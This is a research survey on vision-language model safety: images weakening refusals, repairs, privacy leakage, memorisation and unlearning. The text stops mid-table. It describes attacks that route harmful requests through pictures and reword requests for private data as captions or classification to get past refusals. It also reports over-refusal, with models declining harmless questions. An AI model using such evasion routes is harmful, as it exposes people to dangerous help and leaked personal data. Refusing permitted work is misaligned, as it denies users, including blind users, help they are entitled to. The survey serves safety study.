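
In one check of whether the text and picture versions of a request had the same intent, GPT-5.4-mini judged that 97% of the harmful pairs did, and Gemini 3 Flash judged that 98% did. But the judges' instructions included only the words of the picture version, not the picture. In MM-SafetyBench the picture usually carries the harmful phrase, so it is unclear how the judges could have compared the intent, and the result doesn't show whether a model can recognise harm in the picture.

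In the other, more informative check, Zhang and colleagues took picture requests that the four open models had not refused and had GPT-5.4-mini compare each answer with the original text request. On average, 61.4% of the answers fully addressed the request, 31.0% partly addressed it and 7.1% were off topic. The figures for LLaVA-NeXT (25%, 68.75% and 6.25%) are all exact sixteenths, so they may come from a very small sample. Still, the models had usually identified the user's request from the picture.

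A model can work out what a user wants without recognising it as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, three of the four models gave instructions for installing hidden cameras in private spaces when that activity was named in a picture. The models had clearly read the phrase, but they may not have connected it with the kinds of request they had learned to refuse.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (September 2026), Xiao, Cui and colleagues studied requests whose words are harmless. In some, the picture shows something dangerous. In others, the picture is harmless too, and only the combination is dangerous. For example, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to use both. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the words stated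 the danger, but only 53.3% were safe when the danger was in the picture.

The researchers read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, half from each type of request. In 37%, the answer left out the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, the answer addressed it but raised no safety concern. For example, the model responded to a challenge to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours without mentioning the health risk. These failures come from one model, and an answer can omit a detail that the model detected. Even so, the larger group is the kind of failure that Zhang and colleagues' check could not rule out.

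Xiao and colleagues also compared requests with the same picture and intent but different words. Explicitly harmful words moved the model's representation strongly towards refusal, while the rest of its meaning stayed similar. They suspect that the model gives too little weight to dangerous parts of a picture. In the layers most closely tied to refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text, and harmful image tokens received 3.0% of the attention given to the image (attention is the weight a layer gives to each token). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a picture usually has far more tokens than a question, so each part of it tends to get a smaller share anyway.

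Their results also show a limit of the shift explanation. One of the repairs they tested, ShiftDC, is meant to remove the distortion that pictures cause, much as Liu and colleagues' formula does. On harmless words paired with harmless pictures from the HoliSafe test set, it left the unsafe rates of three models almost unchanged and raised the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B from 56.7% to 86.5%.

The invented example helps to explain why such a repair may do nothing. Suppose harmless words alone give a first number of 1, far below the threshold of 5. Adding a blank picture lowers it to −3, while adding a picture that makes the request dangerous gives −2. Removing the shift of −4 brings that −2 up to 2, and the model still answers. The repair can restore a refusal that the words alone would have triggered, but these words would not have triggered one. For the number to reach the threshold, the model would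 have to detect the danger in the combination of words and picture. The example doesn't explain why the repair made Qwen3-VL worse.

When harmful words come with an irrelevant picture, the shift explains most of the drop in refusals, since removing it brings them nearly back to their level for text. When a request becomes harmful only in combination with a picture, the more likely cause is that the model doesn't recognize the harm well. Many requests that violate privacy resemble this second kind. For example, the words "Who is this?" and a holiday photograph are each harmless, but they become a problem when a stranger sends them together.

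### What repairs cost in usefulness

Repairs that make a model safer can also make it less useful, though Liu and colleagues reported a small loss. With the shift calculated separately for each request, the smaller LLaVA model's score fell from 79.2 to 77.3 on LLaVA-Bench, which rates answers about pictures, and from 68.0% to 66.1% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The larger model lost less than half a point on each. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. The per-request method also takes considerably more computation, because the model has to process the request alone and with a meaningless picture as well.

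Liu and colleagues found that a correction strength of α = 1 worked well, but α = 2 shifted the representations so far that the answers got worse. In the invented example, a harmless request might score 2 alone and −2 with a picture. A correction of 4 returns it to 2, but a correction of 8 raises it to 6, and the model refuses the request.

Zhang and colleagues tested four repairs that adjust a model's representations while it runs, including the one by Liu and colleagues. They reported that these reached average refusal rates of only 56% to 63% on MM-SafetyBench and cut scores on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, by 21% to 32%. But they ran Liu and colleagues' repair with α = 2 and in a single layer, whereas the original worked best when it corrected every layer. The repair probably lowers MMBench scores less than this comparison suggests.

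Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Wang and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of written questions that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 92.0% of the harmless questions before safety training. It answered 77.2% after training on VLGuard mixed with ordinary examples, and 52.0% after training on VLGuard alone. After training with their own method, using harmless medical questions with refusals attached, it answered 90.4%.

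That method also made the model answer fewer ordinary questions about pictures, with the share falling from 100% to 88.4% on the MMInstruct set. Wang and colleagues suspect that their medical data contained many requests to describe an image, which taught the model to refuse similar ones. These refusals would be a serious fault in an app like Be My Eyes, whose users mostly want descriptions. On VizWiz, a test made from blind people's questions, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 55.5%. VLGuard training lowered it slightly more, so the cause may be the ordinary examples in the training mixture, which differed from LLaVA-NeXT's original training data.

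Zhang and colleagues' repair, MMAligner, retrains the model to move harmful picture requests just past the refusal threshold. Separate terms in the training objective penalise harmful requests that fall short of the threshold and those that go far beyond it. Further terms keep the representations of harmless requests where they were. The training used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, each in a text and a picture version.

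Zhang and colleagues report that the average refusal rate on the 772 remaining harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 99.8%, while the average MMBench score fell by about 1.1%. The models refused at most 3.3% of harmless picture requests, up from at most 1.7%, though the percentages suggest a sample of only about 60 requests per model. When the researchers halved the weight of the limit on overshooting, refusals stayed near 100% but the average MMBench score dropped from 70.7 to 63.8.

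These figures come from requests very similar to the training examples. On SaLAD, a test of everyday dangers that the training did not include, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. Further training on 1,000 ordinary examples partly undid the repair, leaving the average on MM-SafetyBench at 83.0%, compared with 44.3% for standard safety training after the same further training. MMAligner requires access to the model's parameters, so only the developer can apply it to a closed model. It also cannot make a model refuse a kind of harm that the language model never learned to refuse in text.

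Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with Wang and colleagues' method, and it refused nearly all harmful requests but many harmless ones too. They report training it on 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, all paired with refusals. They do not mention the 5,000 ordinary examples that Wang and colleagues included to prevent unnecessary refusals, so the comparison is probably unfair to the original method.

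Xiao and colleagues designed their fix for requests whose words are harmless. They extracted a direction from harmful text requests that the model refuses, refined it to have little effect on harmless requests, and added it to the model's representations at one layer. On SIUO, a set of requests in which the words and the picture are each harmless on their own, this reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more. Without the fix, the larger 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was no safer than the 8B model, with an unsafe rate of 54.5% on the same test.

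Some of their results look better than they are. The unsafe rate on VLSBench dropped to 1.5%, but the researchers had used 300 VLSBench examples to build the repair. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, did not change, but they had used its questions as harmless training examples. On LLaVA-Bench, a fairer measure of usefulness, the score fell only from 95.1 to 94.0. On HoliSafe's pairs of harmless words and dangerous pictures, the repaired model still gave unsafe answers 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%.

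Developers can also add safeguards without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues tested two systems that inspect the model's answer before the user sees it. The systems added about seven and nine seconds to each request, and one of them did not raise the average refusal rate for harmful requests. Adding a written safety warning to the user's request took a few milliseconds and raised the average refusal rate to 73.6%, though results ranged from 39% for LLaVA-NeXT to 93% for LLaVA-1.5.

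### What developers report for their newest models

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, reported nearly perfect results for harmful requests that combine text and images. The score is the share of answers that do not break the company's content policy. o3 scored 1 on sexually exploitative content, 0.99 on users' intentions to harm themselves and 1 on instructions for self-harm. The earlier model o1 had scored between 0.95 and 0.97.

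Unlike the GPT-4V card, this card also covers attempts to get around refusals to identify people. Both o1 and o3 scored 1 on ordinary requests to name someone in a photograph, but on adversarial requests o1 scored 0.77 and o3 scored 0.95. OpenAI did not report how often either model wrongly refused harmless questions about pictures. In the company's standard test of written requests, o3 answered 84% of the harmless ones and o1 answered 86%.

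The nearly perfect scores covered only two subjects. OpenAI later introduced broader image tests with its ChatGPT agent. They cover hate, extremism, illicit activity, planning attacks, self-harm and erotic content. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores between 93.5% and 98.7% for o3 and between 96.8% and 100% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Newer models have not improved on every subject, since the older GPT-4o scored 98.9% on hate, higher than both.

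OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models generally performed on par with their predecessors on the image tests, with minor declines that were not statistically significant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

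None of these scores measures how often the models give harmful answers about pictures in everyday use. OpenAI estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of policy violations in ordinary use by having the new model replace the last answer in real conversations, but it excluded every conversation that contained images or other non-text input.

OpenAI's high safety scores are compatible with a large fall in refusals, and so with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4-mini refused only 57% of harmful picture requests. OpenAI counts any answer that complies with its policy as safe, including a harmless reply that is not a refusal, and some MM-SafetyBench requests may not break that policy. GPT-5.4-mini is also smaller than the models in the cards.

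External tests using adversarial images found wide differences in safety between developers' models. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives GPT-5.2 a safe rate of 97.24%, but on one of its benchmarks Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro answered safely only about 60% of the time. Models often failed by including dangerous details in what was presented as a neutral analysis of an image.

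## 2024 to 2026: how images affect instructions to keep information private

Most of the requests in the previous section are harmful whoever makes them, but a request for someone's phone number is a problem only if the number ought to stay private. Developers and users often tell a model which details to keep private. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models still follow these instructions when an image is present.

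### Keeping a secret with a picture attached

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *MULTITRUST*, a benchmark with 32 tasks, six of them on privacy. For one task, they wrote 100 short texts. Each lists several people with one private detail each, such as a password or passport number, followed by an instruction not to reveal that kind of detail and a question about one person's detail.

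The researchers sent each text to 21 models, first alone and then with pictures. Nine of the pictures were irrelevant: random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs. Two relevant pictures contained only writing. One named the kind of detail in question, and the other repeated all the details in the text. Every version included the full text, so the models could answer without the pictures.

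The table gives refusal rates for three models. The figures for Qwen-VL-Plus, a closed model, come from *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which extends the benchmark to 30 models.

| Model | Text only | With irrelevant pictures | With relevant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 version) | 100.00% | 66.78% | 24.00% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.00% | 25.67% | 1.50% |
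| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.00% | 27.87% | 13.00% |

MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its developers attached an image encoder to Llama 2 without changing the language model, so visual training could not have erased its refusals. It refused every request without a picture but only about two thirds with one. The picture in the input must have caused the drop, which fits the shift in internal representations described earlier. mPLUG-Owl2 is also built on Llama 2, but its developers retrained the language model. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a case where multimodal training itself weakened privacy protection.

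More than ten models refused much less often when given pictures, and many of these answered every request. Pictures that repeated all the details lowered refusals more than pictures that only named the kind of detail. The researchers suspect that text in the pictures leads a model to treat the request as a reading task.

Claude 3 refused nearly every request, and adding a picture barely changed that. The InternLM-XComposer models almost never refused, so pictures could hardly lower their refusal rate. GPT-4V's refusal rate rose from 59% without a picture to more than 90% with an irrelevant one. OpenAI's extra refusal training on pictures may have caused this increase, but nobody has tested that explanation.

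The test has some weaknesses. With only 100 texts, the ten-point fall for Qwen-VL-Plus with irrelevant pictures could be partly chance, though the falls for the other two models are too large for that. The researchers also counted a privacy warning as a refusal, so a model that gave a warning and then revealed the password would have passed. The test covers only written answers. A result from October 2026 showed that a model whose training an attacker has tampered with (a "poisoned" model) can also put details from a conversation into images it generates.

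The newest models in the 2025 extension are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures don't show how models released in 2026 behave. In the MMAligner tests, GPT-5.4-mini still refused fewer harmful requests when they came with pictures, but those tests included no confidentiality instructions.

### Recognising private information and withholding it

Another MultiTrust task comes closer to testing contextual integrity. It uses 98 descriptions of information flows, such as a clothing shop collecting customers' buying habits to make recommendations. The model rates how well each flow fits people's privacy expectations, and the researchers calculate the correlation between its ratings and people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

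For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the correlation was 0.48 with text alone, 0.00 with irrelevant pictures and 0.24 with relevant ones. For GPT-4V, it stayed between 0.71 and 0.74. Some of the drops in other models occurred because the researchers scored missing ratings as neutral, and LLaVA-NeXT often failed to give a rating when there was a picture.

Two further tasks tested whether models notice private information in pictures. In the first, models judged whether photographs from Flickr showed something private. Half of the 500 photographs did, and the models were right 72.3% of the time on average. In the second, models judged whether a particular question asked for the private information. For a photograph of an envelope, for example, a question about the address asks for private information, but one about the stamps doesn't. Average accuracy on this task was 55.3%, barely better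 than guessing, although GPT-4V reached 79.0%. A model that can't make this distinction will tend to answer both questions or refuse both.

A model that can recognize private information may still reveal it. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 judged 80.8% of the Flickr photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for Claude 3. Zhang and colleagues then asked the models for private details in 195 photographs, telling them that the pictures came from other people's social media. LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the requests, while Claude 3 refused 97.95%.

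As in MM-Privacy, reading ability affected how much the models leaked. Gemini Pro refused about 1% of the requests and read 65.28% of the rest correctly, so it gave correct details for 126 of the 195 photographs. GPT-4V read more accurately but refused 71.28% of the requests, so it gave correct details for only 43. LLaVA-1.5 misread most of the photographs, so it gave correct details for 38.

The researchers repeated the requests with a reminder that other people's information needs protection. LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate rose from 22.05% to 58.97%, but its correct disclosures fell only from 46 to 37, so most of the added refusals did not prevent a leak. The reminder worked much better on LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA further trained on human preferences, where correct disclosures fell from 30 to 3. It made no useful difference to Gemini Pro.

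The last privacy task paired photographs of 100 celebrities with requests for their personal email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused every request. Other models tended to refuse less often when the request left out the celebrity's name. ShareGPT4V gave a home address for nearly 30% of the celebrities but an email address or phone number for no more than 8%. The researchers had no true addresses for comparison, so the model may have made up the ones it gave.

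### The same request in five wordings

Chen and colleagues used the forms in MM-Privacy to test whether the wording of a task affects what a model discloses. Some of these were photographs of forms that people had filled in by hand. The researchers requested each detail in five ways: a direct request, a caption that had to include the detail, a question-answering task, a sentence to rephrase using the detail, and a classification task in which the detail was the name of the class.

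The table shows how often five of the models gave the correct email address.

| Model | Direct request | Caption | Question answering | Rephrasing | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 (open) | 84% | 70% | 83% | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-4V | 25% | 40% | 75% | 45% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 70% | 65% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% | 25% | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% |

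Idefics2's disclosures fell from 84% to 18%, probably because the model failed at the classification task rather than because it was more cautious. It refused only 8% of the classification requests, and in about three quarters of cases it neither refused nor gave the right address. GPT-4V's disclosures rose instead, from 25% of direct requests to 95% of classification requests, while its refusals fell from 65% to 5%.

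GPT-4o refused every direct request for a social security number but gave the number in 60% of captions. Both kinds of request included a misleading sentence about what the abbreviation for "social security number" meant, which the researchers added because the models otherwise always refused. The 60% therefore overstates the risk from an ordinary request for a caption, but the sentence doesn't explain the difference between captions and direct requests.

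Chen and colleagues conclude that captions and rephrasing are the most dangerous wordings for closed models. Their figures support this only for captions. Averaged over the four closed models and three kinds of detail, the disclosure rate is 37% for question answering, 35% for captions, 26% for classification, 24% for rephrasing and 20% for direct requests. Most of the individual rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 requests. Small differences could therefore be chance, but GPT-4V's jump from 25% to 95% is too large for that.

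Refusal rates also depend on the instructions that come with a test. LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 95% of direct requests in MM-Privacy but none of the requests to read private details from photographs in MultiTrust. For MM-Privacy, Chen and colleagues told the models which phrase to use if they couldn't answer for privacy reasons, and LLaVA-1.5 may simply have repeated it.

For the retention test, the researchers trained the open models on 1,000 records, going through them ten times. When asked directly for memorised details, Idefics2 gave an email address from the training records in 33% of cases, a phone number in 27% and a social security number in 15%. The phone numbers are stronger evidence of memorisation than the email addresses, because some of the invented addresses consist of a first name and a common provider, which a model could guess by luck. Ten passes over a small set of records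 encourage memorisation far more than one appearance in a huge dataset would.

The training format also affected the results. When the researchers trained Idefics2 on questions and answers instead of descriptions, it gave memorised social security numbers in response to 41% of direct requests. They couldn't retrain the closed models, so they measured only how often those models refused, which was more often than in the disclosure test.

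Chen and colleagues also tried defence prompts, which warn the model to check for private information before answering. With one of these, the share of direct requests in which LLaVA-NeXT disclosed an email address fell from 50% to zero, but Idefics2's share went from 84% to 86%. On the retention test, Idefics2's rate for email addresses rose from 33% to 54% with the same warning, and to 50% with each of two others. The researchers don't explain the increase. They didn't test harmless requests, so they can't rule out that LLaVA-NeXT started to refuse everything.

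### Whether reading out a form is a leak

Many correct answers in the disclosure test are appropriate by the standard of contextual integrity, because the user supplied the form. Chen and colleagues respond to this objection by citing an American law on identity documents and OpenAI's usage policies, in addition to the European consent rule discussed earlier. Neither the law nor the policies do much to answer it. The quoted passage of the law covers people who use someone's identification with intent to commit a crime, and an honest loan officer has no such intent. The policies restrict what users may collect, but some collection is lawful.

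The objection is weaker when the picture shows a stranger's details, as in the MultiTrust photographs. A person can read the address in one photograph without help, but a model could collect addresses from thousands. *Defeating Cerberus* (Zhang, Akkus and colleagues, 2025) emphasises this difference in scale. The objection doesn't apply to the retention test, because the details there are not in the picture.

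In the MultiTrust confidentiality test, the secret, a password, arrives together with the question, so whoever sent them already knew it. A failure there matters mainly as a warning about other deployments, such as a bank's assistant that holds customer records and answers questions from strangers. The researchers didn't test a setup in which the secret and the question come from different people.

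The effects of wording are a problem even if the objection is correct. GPT-4o refuses to give the number on the form when asked directly but includes it in a caption, even though the picture, the stated purpose and the information are the same. Either the refusal or the caption must be wrong, depending on whether the user is entitled to the number.

### Refusing harmless questions about pictures

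Models can also refuse too much. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested privacy and fairness in ten vision-language models. In one privacy test, models had to give the age and ethnicity of people in 435 selfies and identity photographs. GPT-4V was the most successful, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 mostly refused. In another test, models had to locate street scenes. On a set of 1,816 images without landmarks, GPT-4o named the right country for 98.16%, the right city for 60.23% and the right postal code for 27.13%.

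GPT-4V was the only model that ever refused to name a location, and it refused in at most 1.61% of cases. GPT-4o's caution therefore seems to depend on whether an image shows a person, although a street scene can reveal where someone lives. Xu and colleagues also tested whether image generators had memorised their training data. The generators reproduced recognisable celebrities and watermarks from that data, but not exact copies of pictures.

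The fairness tests give some idea of how often models refuse harmless requests about people. In one, the model had to write a short story about two people in a photograph, for example as a doctor and a nurse. In another, it had to choose the more historically accurate of two group portraits. Llama 3.2 refused 85.2% of the story requests and 98.9% of the portrait requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 47.6% of the story requests but only 1.6% of the portrait requests. GPT-4o refused none.

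Xu and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 has difficulty telling harmful questions from harmless ones, and they don't attribute these refusals to privacy. Its response to one story about a doctor and a nurse was that it couldn't write sexually explicit content. Some refusals were defensible, because certain stories required the model to decide which of two strangers was bad at mathematics. Llama 3.2's refusals to guess age and ethnicity are weak evidence that it recognises private requests, since it also refused nearly everything else about people. GPT-4o's refusals are better evidence because it answered the harmless questions.

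### Making models refuse requests for personal data

Zhang, Akkus and colleagues developed concept-guided mitigation, a way to make a vision-language model refuse requests for personal data without retraining it. They change only the language model, because they assume it represents personal data in much the same way whether the data comes from text or an image.

They began with 2,000 text samples, some with personal details and some without, and told the model which kind each one was. In a given layer, let Δ be the representation of a sample with personal details minus that of a sample without them. They calculated this difference for many random pairs and found the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

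Σ (v · Δ)²

In an invented example, two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The sum of squares is 9 + 9 = 18 along the direction (1, 0) and 1 + 1 = 2 along (0, 1). The method therefore chooses (1, 0), the direction in which samples with personal details consistently differ from the others. In the real models, comparing only the positions of two new samples along v identified the one with personal details more than 95% of the time.

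The researchers then added a multiple of v to the model's weights in several later layers. This makes the model behave as if personal data were more prominent in the input, which triggers its existing tendency to refuse. The change is permanent, so it adds no computation when the model answers.

Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT were tested on pictures of tables and on mock profiles that combined a face with invented contact details. The unmodified models refused fewer than 2% of requests for those details. The modified models refused 93.3% on average, and at most 1.3% of unrelated questions about other pictures. On real scanned documents, the modified models refused 90.5% to 96.5% of questions that involved personal data and 0.5% to 6.5% of those that didn't.

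A written warning in the system instruction was much less reliable. It made the two versions built on Vicuna refuse every request, including unrelated ones, while the version built on Mistral still answered every request about the tables. These results add to the doubt about Chen and colleagues' defence prompt, which also brought LLaVA-NeXT's refusals close to 100%.

The 93.3% includes some unintelligible answers, which the researchers counted as refusals. The strength of the change also needs careful tuning, because refusals of both private and harmless requests rise steeply within a narrow range. When a profile included a picture of a face, the model occasionally described the person and guessed where they lived from their appearance and name instead of refusing.

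By the standard of contextual integrity, the modified model's main fault is that it ignores who is asking. It would usually refuse to help a blind person with a letter about her own account, just as it would refuse a thief. The method suits a service that never needs to handle personal data, but it would badly impair one like Be My Eyes, which blind people use to read such letters.

Training can also make models follow confidentiality instructions again. In their 2025 extension of MultiTrust, Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same safety dataset. The version trained only to imitate good answers refused 10.33% of requests in the confidentiality test, while the version trained to prefer good answers over bad ones refused 100%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers trained the first version themselves but used an existing model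 for the second.

Compared with the original LLaVA-1.5, the second version also improved far more at refusing than at judging what is private. Its average score rose from 26.78 to 99.32 out of 100 on the three tasks that call for refusals, and from 48.27 to 53.80 on the three that test whether a model recognises private information and its proper use.

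## 2024 to 2026: what models remember from training images and whether it can be removed

A model that refuses to give out a memorised detail still contains it, and a different question may elicit the detail. Since 2024, researchers have measured what models memorise from training images and tested whether developers can remove it.

### Answers recovered from blanked-out documents

*Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2024) studied models that answer questions about scanned documents. The researchers used DocVQA, a public collection of letters, reports, tickets and similar documents, with about 40,000 training questions whose answers appear on the page. They covered each answer with a white box and asked the training question again. A model that still answered correctly could not have read the answer from the page.

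A model could still guess an answer correctly, because some answers, such as figure numbers and certain company names, recur often. So the researchers trained a second copy of each model without the test documents, and counted an answer as memorised if only the model trained on the document could recover it. They also checked the test answers by hand and kept 4,654 that the box hid completely and the rest of the page did not reveal.

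Donut, a small document model, had memorised 63 of these answers, or 1.4%, at its highest image resolution. Some were people's names, travel destinations or ticket numbers that appeared only once or twice in the training data. Removing duplicates, a common remedy for memorisation, does not prevent a model from memorising a detail that appears once. PaLI-3, a larger model first trained on general web data, revealed no personal details at high resolution. Most of what it recovered was general knowledge, such as the meaning of an acronym.

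Training varies from run to run, so a comparison of two models could mislabel some answers. As a check, the researchers trained models on 50 random versions of the dataset, with each answer in 25 of them, and calculated

M = P(recovered | in the training data) − P(recovered | not in the training data)

A score of 1 means that every model trained on the document recovered the answer and no other model did. The answers counted as memorised scored anywhere between 0 and 1. For most of them, models rarely recovered the answer without having trained on the document, though training on it did not always lead to memorisation.

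Lower image resolution limits disclosure, but it made memorisation much worse. As the researchers reduced the resolution in steps, the number of answers that Donut memorised rose from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756, or 16% of the total. Training reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error, and when the print is too blurred to read, memorising the answer is the easiest way to do that.

The attacker in this test has the exact training question and a copy of the document that lacks only the secret. The attack recovers less when the attacker has less information. When the researchers removed all text from the page, the number recovered from Donut fell from 63 to 26, and most of the personal details still recovered had appeared more than six times in training. Rewording the question also reduced the number, though the attack still recovered a few details that had appeared only once. The question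 mattered more than the picture. When the researchers asked the training question about an unrelated document, they still recovered four answers from Donut and 21 from Pix2Struct, another document model. They recovered nothing when they used the right document with an unrelated question.

Rewording questions before they reach the model, or adding random characters to them, was a poor defence. These measures left between 26 and 38 memorised answers in Donut and cut its score on ordinary document questions by 3.1 to 12.5 points. Changing the training data worked far better. For each training example, Pinto and colleagues added a copy with the answer blanked out and taught the model to reply that the answer was not present. This left two memorised answers in Donut and none in the other models, and it raised their scores on ordinary questions by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Pinto and colleagues warn that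 the new reply might itself be a sign that a document was in the training data.

### Details that the training task does not need

Donut memorised details it had been trained to give as answers, and the retention test by Chen and colleagues also trained models on the details themselves. Two experiments from 2025 tested details that appeared in the picture but were not taught directly.

When a model trains on a picture, a question and an answer a₁, …, aₙ, the loss usually covers only the answer:

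L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | picture, question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The probability of the answer in this formula depends on the picture, so each training step changes the parameters to make the answer more likely given everything the picture shows. If a background detail helps predict the answer, training can link the two, even though the formula doesn't reward the model for reproducing the picture.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, trained Gemma 3, an open model, to name 100 invented people from generated photographs. They also gave each person a random three-digit "favourite number" and printed it on the pictures. They used this number instead of real private data, such as social security numbers, because the model would have refused to give out such data whether or not it remembered it.

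To look for traces of the numbers, they put either the person's own number or another person's number on a test picture and measured the loss on the name. If the loss tends to be lower with the right number, the model has connected that number with the person. They summarised the comparison with a score called AUC, for "area under the curve", which here equals

AUC = P(loss with a right number < loss with a wrong number)

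Suppose three pictures with right numbers have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three with wrong numbers have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The right number has the lower loss in seven of the nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong number, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In the experiment, the AUC rose from about 0.5 to about 0.70 after 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. The two numbers being compared both came from the training data, so the AUC measures the model's memory of which number belongs to whom. In an ordinary membership inference test, an AUC of 0.70 would instead mean a 70% chance of ranking a randomly chosen trained item above an untrained one.

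With an AUC of 0.70, an attacker who could measure the loss for all 1,000 possible numbers would find the right one very roughly 300 places down a list ranked by loss. This is not the same as being able to recover 70% of the numbers. When the researchers tried to extract them directly, the success rate was near zero.

The numbers were also not entirely irrelevant, because each person always appeared with the same number, which made it a clue to their name. A house number visible in every photograph of a woman would be a similar clue.

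Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, removed this clue by adding watermarks with invented usernames and ID numbers to randomly chosen training pictures. Given a picture and its question x, the watermark u does not help predict the answer y, so p(y | x, u) = p(y | x). They argue that a model may memorise the watermark anyway because it trains on small batches, here of 32 examples. In one batch, the same username might appear by chance on three pictures whose answer is "red", and the resulting update pushes the model to associate the username with "red". These effects average out to zero over all possible batches, but not within a single batch.

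Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. They compared the updates from the same batch with and without watermarks and found that the two differed more when the batch was smaller. But averaging over more examples dilutes the effect of any small change to the images, whether or not the model memorises it.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal representations, whether a picture carried one of five usernames from the training data or one of five new ones. For Qwen-VL, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence of memory, because accuracy on the same test was already 85.5% before the model had trained on any watermarks. The usernames were visible in the pictures, so the classifier could learn which ones belonged to which group.

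The classifier also scored above 90% when the researchers asked the model for the user's ID number, which was not in the picture. They conclude that the model had linked usernames to ID numbers, but the classifier can again identify the group from the visible username, even if the model has not memorized the number. When the researchers asked the model for the ID numbers and checked its answers, none were correct.

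Traces of training data that are too weak to reveal a secret can still show that a developer used someone's pictures. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaVA's answers with the reference answers for 1,000 items from its training data and 1,000 others. The answers were slightly closer for the items from the training data, but the AUC for single items was only 0.5673. It rose above 0.8 when the researchers tested sets of five items that were either all in the training data or all absent from it. The CLIP face test also combined many photographs of one person.

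Averaging explains only part of this improvement. If the similarity scores followed a normal distribution, averaging five of them would raise the AUC from 0.57 to about 0.65. Hu and colleagues also used temperature, a setting T that controls how random a model's output is. If zⱼ is the model's score for token j, the token's probability is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Raising the temperature T makes the token probabilities more even. In the researchers' illustration, this cuts the probability of the right token from 0.93 to 0.17 for an item in the training data, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for an item outside it. So answers about training items get worse faster as the temperature rises. Many services let users change this setting.

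A set of five images suits medical data because a patient with lung cancer may have several X-rays with the same diagnosis. As with the CLIP face test, a positive result could expose the patient's illness or help the patient trace misuse of the scans.

### Forget sets and retain sets

When someone asks a developer to delete their data, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, but doing so for every request costs too much. Unlearning changes the trained model instead. Researchers test it with a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. For a deletion request, the forget set might contain questions about the requester and the retain set questions about other people. Accuracy should fall on the forget set and stay the same on the retain set. Both sets are needed because a model that had lost all its knowledge would also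 do badly on the forget set.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. A common variant minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), so that the model gets worse on the forget set while it continues ordinary training on the retain set.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, built an early benchmark for removing what models have learned about people. They taught LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 facts about 500 invented people with generated faces, then tried to make the models forget 5%, 10% or 15% of those people. Half of the questions came with a picture of the person and half were text only. The benchmark also has new views of the forgotten faces and reworded questions, to test whether forgetting extends beyond the exact training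 examples. It includes questions about 153 real celebrities to detect damage to older knowledge.

No form of unlearning was best on every task. Unlearning from text alone worked better when the models had to write an answer or fill in a blank, while unlearning with pictures worked better on multiple-choice questions with pictures. Methods that removed more information about the people to be forgotten also did more damage elsewhere. A written instruction not to reveal private information did little damage but was the least effective option on LLaVA.

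### Uneven forgetting across pictures and text

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) used the MLLMU-Bench profiles to teach a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 about 100 invented people, then tried to remove what it had learned about 50 of them. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after gradient ascent, and its score on MMBench, the general test of visual understanding.

| Test | Before | After |
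|---|---|---|
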